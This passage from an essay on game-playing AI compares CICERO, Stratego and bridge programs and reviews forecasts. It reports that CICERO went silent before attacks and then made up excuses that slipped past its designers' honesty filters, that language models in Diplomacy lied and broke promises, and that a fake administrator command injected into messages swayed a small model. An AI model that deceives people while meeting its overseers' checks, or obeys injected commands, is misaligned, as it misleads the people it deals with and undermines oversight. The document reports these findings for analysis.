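People and CICERO each tried to persuade in about 8 per cent of their messages, but people persuaded each other about twice as often as CICERO persuaded them. CICERO partly made up for this by writing more, sending about 205 messages per seat compared with 107 for people.

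Suspicion may explain some of the difference. People thought 14.4 per cent of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of other people's. Nobody in the 2022 league was on guard against a program, so CICERO's suggestions may have worked better there.

It is less clear how well people could tell which players were CICERO. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that people did this reliably, with an F-score of 0.81 by the end of a game. An F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the programs a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were CICERO, so someone who accused all six would have scored about 0.8.

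In another experiment, copies of CICERO played 180 games among themselves, and only three of the seven players in each game could send messages. Those three wrote freely in a third of the games, sent only messages about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. Messages about moves produced the best results, an estimated 0.2 supply centres more than random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

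Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that CICERO won through strategy and that its communication played no clear part. The experiment supports them, though less firmly than the comparison with France suggests. The average player holds about five centres, and the interval allows for communication raising that by nearly a fifth. CICERO's designers had also built its messages to influence people, but no people played in these games.

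The persuasion figures are also limited because they count only suggestions that changed somebody's orders, and so miss friendly messages that stop a neighbour from planning an attack in the first place. Such messages seem to matter. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reports that in 4,000 games between people, building rapport, offering reassurance and discussing moves were among the best predictors of success. This is only a correlation, and players in a strong position may find it easier to be friendly.

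Mowshowitz was probably wrong about CICERO's tactics, but he may have been right about the value of talking a lot. A player who never writes looks like an enemy, and CICERO wrote to everyone, even if it was not especially persuasive. The evidence suggests that most of its strength came from choosing good orders, while its messages were good enough for people to keep working with it. Nobody appears to have published a more direct test, in which CICERO would play with people, sometimes with its messages and sometimes without.

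### The dispute over honesty

Meta's claim that CICERO was "largely honest" referred to its design, in which each message had to fit the orders CICERO was planning at that moment. Some press coverage gave the opposite impression. Wongkamjan and colleagues quote The Washington Post as calling the model "adept at negotiation and trickery".

Their own figures partly support Meta. CICERO broke commitments to people in 0.76 per cent of its messages, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for people. The comparison is rough, because only about half of the cases that the automatic method flagged were real, and the method missed vaguer promises such as an offer of alliance.

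The people in these games were poor judges of honesty. They suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as other people, although it broke fewer commitments. Among the messages they sent one another, they marked 162 as probable lies and were right about five. They also lied more to CICERO, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to other people. (The published rates of 3.7 and 0.6 per cent divide both counts by all the messages that people sent.)

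Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop CICERO, gave a less flattering account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected behaviour by AI systems. He said that CICERO generally did not lie about its plans, but that it often stopped writing to a player when it was about to attack them or do something else they would dislike. Its filters had rejected all the honest messages it generated about the plan, because sending them would have hurt its chances.

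On the next turn, CICERO would often apologise and say that it would have changed its orders if it had seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra assumed that it had learned this from human players, who often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well if CICERO did not use it twice on the same person. The player would treat the move as an honest mistake and continue the alliance, with CICERO now in a better position.

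That excuse was false, since CICERO had processed the message and chosen its orders anyway. But Meta's safeguards compared messages with CICERO's planned orders, and a false excuse for not replying did not contradict any of them. CICERO could therefore mislead people while meeting its designers' standard.

Mowshowitz wrote that CICERO did not mislead players on purpose but was quite willing to go back on its word. He thought this was closer to correct play than most people realise, but that anyone who knew about it could exploit it by asking CICERO about its plans every turn.

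Commenters under his post disagreed about whether any of this mattered outside the game. One accused Meta of talking about cooperation while ignoring CICERO's ability to deceive. Another replied that this was hardly deception, and compared CICERO to a computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization* that sometimes attacks after signing a peace treaty.

Meta's claim that CICERO was largely honest is defensible in its designers' narrow sense of "honest", but too generous in the ordinary sense. Breaking agreements without warning, going silent before attacking and then inventing an excuse is fairly typical of Diplomacy players, but people would not normally call someone who did these things largely honest.

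A player can also deceive people in Diplomacy without saying anything false. Zijlstra described a no-press game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, then appeared to make peace by building fleets and repeatedly supporting his units for no tactical reason. Once he had started to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack.

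### Grading Kokotajlo's prediction

In a 2021 story, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI would play Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. Bakhtin and colleagues published their CICERO result online on 22 November 2022. If "human experts" includes the stronger regular players in an online league, the prediction came true between two and three years early.

On a stricter reading, "human experts" means the leading tournament players, and the program would have to match them in games with full-length negotiations, without hiding that it was a program. CICERO's league games do not meet this standard. The 2024 games come closer, because the human players knew about the program and, according to Wongkamjan and colleagues, it beat top players among them, but the games were still short and CICERO held most of the seats. No published test had met the strict standard by the end of 2025, so on this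 reading the prediction was too optimistic or, at best, unconfirmed.

The loose reading fits the wording better, because "experts" need not mean champions. Kokotajlo later accepted that the milestone had come early. He also overestimated what it would take, since CICERO did not need a very large model or practice games against huge numbers of people.

### Alarm and indifference

Some readers found the news alarming. One commenter under Mowshowitz's post called it the most depressing thing they had ever seen in AI, and later confirmed that this was not an exaggeration. They were upset by Meta's pride in a program that talked to people to form alliances against others, not by the technology, which they thought already existed. Another commenter saw CICERO as a striking example of one system combining language, cooperation, bargaining and planning.

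The commenter who thought they might have given full-press Diplomacy a 30 to 45 per cent chance a few weeks earlier had a different worry. CICERO had mainly changed their view of how easily companies would justify risky projects. They recalled the figure, which was not a recorded forecast, to explain why the technical result had not surprised them more.

Mowshowitz wrote that the news had barely changed his views overall, because some parts had been easier than he expected and others harder. He claimed no credit for foresight. He guessed that he would have called Diplomacy hard if asked in general terms, but would have been much less sceptical if told the games would be short and anonymous.

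Mowshowitz also reported a disagreement about what the result implied for AI research. The writer Gwern saw it as support for the idea that larger models would succeed where specialists expected difficulty. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis stressed how many separate parts people had designed by hand. Mowshowitz leaned towards Marcus and Davis. CICERO's design supports their view, since its language model was small even for 2022 and depended on a planner and a long series of filters.

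A commenter elsewhere thought the alarm was misplaced because CICERO was a complicated, specialised system, but expected somebody to achieve the same with a more general model "in the next year or two". No such result appeared by the end of that period, around the end of 2024.

### Language models at the board

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in words and lists the legal orders, so that any language model can play full-press Diplomacy without special training. Even models with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, could finish games.

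In the main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small, in games that ended by the game year 1925 at the latest. It earned points for surviving, for the centres it held and for winning early. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, and the small model Gemma 3 12B had the lowest, 29.4. Between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid.

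The models' play depended heavily on their instructions. With basic instructions, one small model ordered its units to stay put 58.9 per cent of the time. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand attacks, with lines such as "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards", the figure fell to 24.1 per cent. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine. Poor results in such tests may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model's ability.

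Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the most successful models learned to lie and betray. Duffy and colleagues tried to measure this by having another language model judge whether four of the models kept their promises. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi K2. But some of the apparent betrayals were probably mistakes, because promises to support another player's unit were among the most often broken, and the models frequently wrote invalid support orders.

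A model that plays well against other models also won't necessarily play well against people. In one experiment, Duffy and colleagues had a model play Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, and told it to win the others over. Lying worked 11 per cent of the time. Inserting a fake administrator's command that the recipient must obey worked 31 per cent of the time on a small model that had no instructions about such tricks, but it presumably wouldn't work on human players.

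Duffy and colleagues left games against people for future work, and as of early October 2026 no published test of general-purpose models against people at full-press Diplomacy had been found. Much stronger models have appeared since the Duffy tests, so the scores from those tests are a poor guide to how well the best current models could play.

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a question titled *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*, which covers 40 games on webDiplomacy by 2028. On 19 April 2026 traders put the chance at 56 per cent, though few people had taken part. The standard is much lower than the one CICERO met, since any score above the human average is enough. Over only 40 games, even a model no better than the average player would have a good chance of passing by luck. The estimate therefore also depends on whether anybody will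 run the test.

No system has been shown to be superhuman at full-press Diplomacy. Dharna and colleagues describe CICERO and Diplodocus as superhuman, and Wongkamjan and colleagues call CICERO's strategy superhuman, but neither group shows that a program is clearly better than the best human players at the whole game. CICERO came second among the regular players in its league, and it was less persuasive than the people it played in 2024.

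## Why the order of the results was misjudged

Stratego programs became superhuman in 2025, almost three years after a Diplomacy program had matched good online players. At bridge, where forecasters had been most hopeful, no program is known to have beaten top players at the full game. Nobody seems to have ranked the three games in advance, so the surprise comes from combining separate opinions about each. The expert tables of 1990 and 2002 had bridge programs beating most human players, Wolf thought in 2018 that master-level Stratego was out of reach of the usual techniques, and Bachrach said in 2021 that work on negotiation was in its early days.

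The games differ in several ways that could explain what happened.

| | Bridge | Stratego | Diplomacy with negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two pairs | Two opponents | Seven, with shifting alliances |
| Possible lines of play | At most about 10^103 | About 10^452 to 10^535 | No agreed figure; up to 10^24 sets of orders for one player in a turn |
| Hidden at the start | About 8 × 10^16 layouts of the other hands | Over 10^33 arrangements of enemy pieces | Other players' orders and private talks |
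| Communication | 38 calls, whose meanings partners must disclose | None | Free private conversation |
| Records used in training | A million robot deals, for some bidding programs | None | 125,261 human games |
| Main developers | Individuals and small firms | DeepMind, then university researchers | Meta and DeepMind |
| Best-known result against people | NooK outscored eight champions as declarer (2022) | Ataraxos beat the leading player by 15 wins to one, with four draws (2025) | CICERO scored 1.8 times an average player's share (2022) |
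| Level shown | Expert or better at declarer play only | Superhuman | Human-level in a fast online league |

### The size of the games

In the 1990s, a game's size was a sensible guide to its difficulty for computers, and programs did prove weaker at larger games. Hsu lists estimates of the number of possible lines of play: 10^58 for Othello, 10^123 for chess, 10^150 for Chinese chess, 10^226 for shogi and 10^360 for Go. Programs beat the human champions at Othello and chess in 1997. By 2007 they had reached professional 7-dan level at Chinese chess and reportedly professional 2-dan at shogi, but in 2011 they were still amateur 3-dan at Go.

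The forecasters relied only partly on the number of positions in each game. Go-moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, has about 10^105 positions and chess only 10^46, but Allis solved go-moku in the mid-1990s because it has far fewer lines of play than chess. The 2002 study concluded that the number of lines mattered more than the number of positions. Its list of game sizes left out bridge, and Allis's doubts about bridge concerned bidding rather than the game's size.

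Still, anyone who applied the rule to bridge would have been badly misled. Multiplying the roughly 10^47 possible auctions by the 10^39 ways to play the cards and the 8 × 10^16 layouts of the hidden hands gives about 10^103. Even this generous count is smaller than the figure for chess. Based on size alone, bridge champions should have lost to computers at about the same time as Kasparov did.

Stratego fits the rule better than it first seems to. It is larger than Go, and its leading player lost to a program eight or nine years after the leading Go players did. Bridge is the exception, though with all four hands visible it is as easy as its size suggests. *The State of Automated Bridge Play* (Bethe, 2010) reports that the best-known solver, Deep Finesse, took an average of six seconds on a deal with a given contract and declarer, and that GIB had been faster. But Bethe points out that even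 perfect information would not guarantee that a partnership could reach the best contract in the auction, because its bidding system may have no sequence of bids that leads there.

The number of possible positions in a game also matters less when a program learns general patterns. Stratego has as many as 10^115 positions, and Ataraxos trained on about 2 × 10^11, so almost all the positions it might face were new to it. Its network had to evaluate them by their resemblance to positions from its training.

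### Hidden information and the relation between players

After AlphaGo, many researchers saw hidden information as the next obstacle. Noam Brown, who worked on poker before CICERO, said on the podcast No Priors that reasoning about what other players know was the big thing programs still could not do. Li and colleagues attributed most of the difficulty of bridge to its hidden cards, since programs could solve the game easily when all the cards were visible.

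The amount of hidden information did not decide the order of the results, though it did delay success at Stratego. Programs beat professionals in 2017 at two-player poker, which has 1,326 possible hands, and took another eight years to do the same at Stratego, which has 10^33 hidden arrangements. But if the amount of hidden information had decided the order, programs would have succeeded at bridge well before Stratego, and Diplomacy, where every piece is in view, should have been easier than both.

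The relation between the players is a better guide to the order of the results. The 2020 DeepMind paper *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* attributes programs' success at two-player zero-sum games to the fact that any equilibrium in such a game is optimal, a result that goes back to John von Neumann in 1928. Bridge partners, by contrast, can get stuck with a poor set of agreements.

Results from other games support this. Programs have become superhuman at two-player poker, Fog of War chess, Barrage Stratego and the two-player version of Diplomacy. In Generals.io, a program by Straka and colleagues reached first place on a public two-player ranking of more than 5,000 people. All of these contests are between two players. The main exception is six-player poker, where a program that Brown helped build beat professionals in 2019. But poker players are not allowed to form alliances, so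 a player who wants to hurt another gets less help from the rest than in Diplomacy.

CICERO's success is harder to explain, because Diplomacy has seven players who depend on one another. Part of the explanation is that CICERO reached only human level. It also avoided the mismatch between self-play and human habits by keeping its play close to records of human games. Having seven players instead of two may explain why nobody has shown superhuman play at full Diplomacy, but it doesn't explain why Diplomacy programs reached human level as early as they did.

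It also gives no reason to expect bridge to take longer than Diplomacy. A Diplomacy program has to cooperate with the six people it plays against, while a bridge program can have a copy of itself as its partner and needs to understand people only as opponents.

*A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* compares bridge to Hanabi, in which partners must share information, and to the Chinese card game dou dizhu, in which teams compete. In dou dizhu, one player, the landlord, races to get rid of a larger hand against two peasants who cooperate through the cards they play. Sokota and colleagues applied the methods behind Ataraxos to both games. They set new Hanabi records for every number of players from two to five, and beat the two leading dou dizhu programs.

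A method that works for each half of the problem may well work for bridge. But beating other dou dizhu programs is weaker evidence than beating champions, and neither dou dizhu nor Stratego requires partners to explain their signals to an opponent. Nobody appears to have published a version of Ataraxos for bridge.

### Shared languages and unfamiliar partners

Ordinary language turned out to have an advantage over bidding, because all the players already spoke it. Many people had expected it to be the last thing computers would master, as Bachrach's answer suggests. But CICERO's language model had already been trained on English text, and it learned how players negotiate from records of their messages.

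Getting those messages took some luck. Brown told No Priors that he had searched online for records of Diplomacy games. One popular site regularly deleted its data to save space and others refused to share theirs, so webDiplomacy was practically the only useful source. He said the project would never have happened without its cooperation. A forecaster in 2015 could hardly have known that progress would depend so much on one hobby website's records.

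Diplomacy players can also clear up a misunderstanding. When CICERO objected to a move it had proposed, the player controlling Italy could point this out in the next message. A bridge player who is unsure what a partner's bid means cannot ask and still has to choose a call.

There are plenty of records of bridge, but human pairs use many incompatible bidding systems. A program that learned from all of them without knowing each pair's agreements would learn a mixture that suited none. DeepMind's method for learning to bid needed deals in which everyone used the same conventions, so the researchers trained it on deals played by WBridge5.

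This explanation has a serious weakness, because a program can simply adopt a published system. DeepMind's did. A version that kept to Standard American Yellow Card, which satisfies the disclosure rules, beat WBridge5 by 0.56 IMPs a deal over 10,000 deals. A version that had trained with copies of itself won by 0.85, so keeping to the simple system cost about 0.3 IMPs a deal. That is a substantial price at the top level, where 0.5 IMPs separate an expert from the best in the world, but it would not have ruled out a serious attempt at the full game. (DeepMind also tested the program with a human partner. It did 0.97 IMPs a deal better than WBridge5, with a standard error of 0.76, but the test had only 32 deals and the human was one of the paper's authors.)

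Research on Hanabi is a useful check because the game consists almost entirely of understanding a partner. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player may play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. A perfect score is 25. The third wrong play ends the game, and under strict scoring the players then get zero.

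A hint can convey more than its literal meaning. If a player points out a single blue card, the literal meaning is only that the card is blue, but a partner may reason that nobody would waste a hint on a useless card, and play it. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much players depend on such reasoning. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and compared this with how often such plays failed.

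Pairs of people failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal calculation predicted. For pairs of simple rule-based programs, the difference was almost zero. When people played with three programs, the literal calculation gave similar risks of failure for each, between 38 and 41 per cent, but the actual failure rates ranged from 14 to 34 per cent. People did better with the two programs that chose hints by considering what the partner would do. The human pairs came from a website whose members publish their conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller difference.

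In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested how well programs cooperate with players they have not met. They built stand-ins for human players by training networks on 101,096 two-player games from that same website, then improved the networks through self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits. An earlier program had averaged 24.61 points out of 25 when playing with copies of itself. A program trained only by ordinary self-play averaged 10.16 with the stand-ins.

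Programs that learned from human games did better if they had enough of them. One Hanabi program trained with an imitation of human players. It scored 19.41 when the imitation was built from 1,858 games and 22.59 when it was built from the full collection, almost as much as the stand-ins scored with each other. The second score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers built the stand-ins from the same games. But it supports the idea that CICERO succeeded because it had a large record of people using a shared language, since all the games in the Hanabi collection followed one family of conventions.

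Off-Belief Learning scored 21.04 without using any human games, which suggests that human records are not always necessary. The method begins with a player that treats its partner's past moves as if they were random, so it takes each hint literally. The second player assumes that the hints came from the first, the third assumes that they came from the second, and so on. Each player can therefore add conventions that follow from the previous player's behaviour, without inventing an arbitrary code.

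This works well in Hanabi because the rules give every hint a definite literal meaning. The literal meaning of a bridge bid gives a program less to reason from. Three diamonds, for example, is an offer to win nine tricks with diamonds as trumps. From this, a program could work out simple, natural bidding, but probably not the specific artificial conventions that an expert partner uses. It wouldn't need those conventions if its partner were a copy of itself.

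The evidence from general language models is less certain. Dizdarević and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, without special training in Hanabi, averaged 5.43 points in two-player games with stand-ins for human players, and 9.91 when given a description of the human conventions. They tested only 100 games with a model from early 2025, so we can probably infer little about current models from these scores.

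Unfamiliar partners are therefore a difficulty that self-play alone does not remove. This difficulty matters more in Diplomacy than in a bridge match between a pair of programs and a pair of champions.

### Who worked on which game

Large laboratories worked on Stratego and Diplomacy until they had complete programs, but mostly left bridge to small firms and individuals. Sokota and colleagues say the earlier industrial work on Stratego took several years, dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Author counts are a crude measure of effort, but they differ greatly. The DeepNash paper has 34 authors, while for the leading bridge programs Bethe names two for Jack (Kuijf and Heemskerk) and one for WBridge5 (Costel).

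Brown explained on No Priors how he came to work on Diplomacy. In 2019, after his success at poker, people were suggesting Hanabi, the party game Werewolf and the board game Settlers of Catan as the next challenge. He thought five people could crack Catan in a year. DeepMind had recently beaten strong players at the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI had done the same at Dota 2 and released the language model GPT-2. Brown wanted a problem that nobody could solve just by scaling up existing methods, so he and his colleagues chose Diplomacy, the hardest game they could think of.

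He did not mention bridge among the candidates. In the March 2022 post that Vanian quotes, he called bridge unsolved and added that he was not working on it.

DeepMind did try part of bridge. Seven of its researchers wrote the 2020 paper on bidding, and three of them (Edward Lockhart, Neil Burch and Tom Eccles) also co-wrote the DeepNash paper two years later. The bidding team did not build a program for the whole game. Bethe had observed in 2010 that bridge researchers tended to study one part of the game at a time: bidding, ordinary cardplay, or play with all cards visible.

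Money alone cannot explain the order. Six researchers built a superhuman Stratego program for less than $8,000 in computing, after DeepMind had spent several hundred times as much without reaching that level. Brown's six-player poker program cost under $150 to train, and he thought people could have built it 20 years earlier if they had known the method. Bridge has also had more sustained work than Stratego in some respects, with annual championships for programs since 1997.

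Bridge has lacked a team that applies recent methods to bidding, declarer play and defence together and then arranges a long match against experts. Few people specialise in games of hidden information. For example, Hengyuan Hu worked on both Off-Belief Learning and Ataraxos, and Gabriele Farina worked on both CICERO's planning method and Ataraxos. If a few such researchers choose one game, another can remain an open problem for years, whether or not it is harder.

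The effort explanation is difficult to test, however, because researchers choose games partly by how hard the games look. They may have avoided bridge because they expected the disclosure rules to be troublesome, saw less to learn from it, or rarely played it themselves. Brown explained why he chose Diplomacy but did not say why he didn't choose bridge.

### Which results count as success

The order also depends on the standard. If a program only has to play about as well as strong humans in a reasonable test, bridge may have come first. GIB finished 12th among leading experts at declarer play in 1998, and in 2005 Jack did well at the complete game in six of its seven matches against strong Dutch pairs. DeepNash and CICERO did not reach a comparable level until 2022. The evidence from Jack's matches is thin, but the 2022 tests of DeepNash and CICERO also had weaknesses.

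If a program has to be clearly better than the best humans at the whole game, computers have succeeded only at Stratego. They have not met that standard in bridge or full-press Diplomacy, and neither game is obviously closer to it. One can say that computers succeeded at Diplomacy before bridge only by comparing CICERO's human-level result with the lack of a superhuman result in bridge.

NooK's victory adds to the confusion, because NooK outscored champions only at cardplay, which is one part of bridge. According to *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks*, players at human world championships differ so little in cardplay that bidding decides the outcome.

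The order of the results is less surprising when all three games are judged by the same standard. The early forecasts for bridge were mostly about beating ordinary or good players, and programs did that long before 2022. It is still surprising that programs became superhuman at Stratego before bridge, and that CICERO reached human level at Diplomacy so soon after researchers began serious work on negotiation in ordinary language.

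### What forecasters could have used

A forecaster in 1990 who compared the sizes of the games or the amounts of hidden information would have wrongly expected superhuman play in bridge before Stratego. Using von Neumann's 1928 result, the forecaster could also have distinguished games between two opponents from other games, and so expected Stratego to come before bridge or Diplomacy. But the forecaster could not have used this distinction to predict a date, because nobody in 1990 had a learning method that could take advantage of it in a game as large as Stratego.

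The importance of language models and human records became clear only around 2019. Brown acted on the first signs, and Kokotajlo made a similar judgement two years later. By the end of 2020, a careful observer could also have expected faster progress on Diplomacy, because DeepMind and Meta were publishing on it regularly. Before then, predicting where the effort would go meant predicting the interests of a few researchers. Anyone could have made the argument about standards from the start by writing down what would count as success, as David Levy did for his chess bet.

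Three games are too few to choose between these explanations. Three games have only six possible orders, so an explanation that ranked them at random would match the actual order one time in six. If five explanations were independent random guesses, the chance that at least one would match is about 60 per cent (1 − (5/6)^5). People who already know the order will also tend to think of explanations that fit it.

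The relation between players is the best-supported explanation, because it also fits results from poker, Generals.io and Fog of War chess. But researchers often chose two-player games because they had a theory for them, so these results are not independent evidence that such games are easier. A serious attempt at bridge would be more informative. If a small team using methods like those of Ataraxos soon beat the best human pairs while disclosing what its bids meant, lack of effort would look like the main reason for the delay. If several well-equipped teams tried for years and failed, the difficulty of partnership bidding would be the better explanation.
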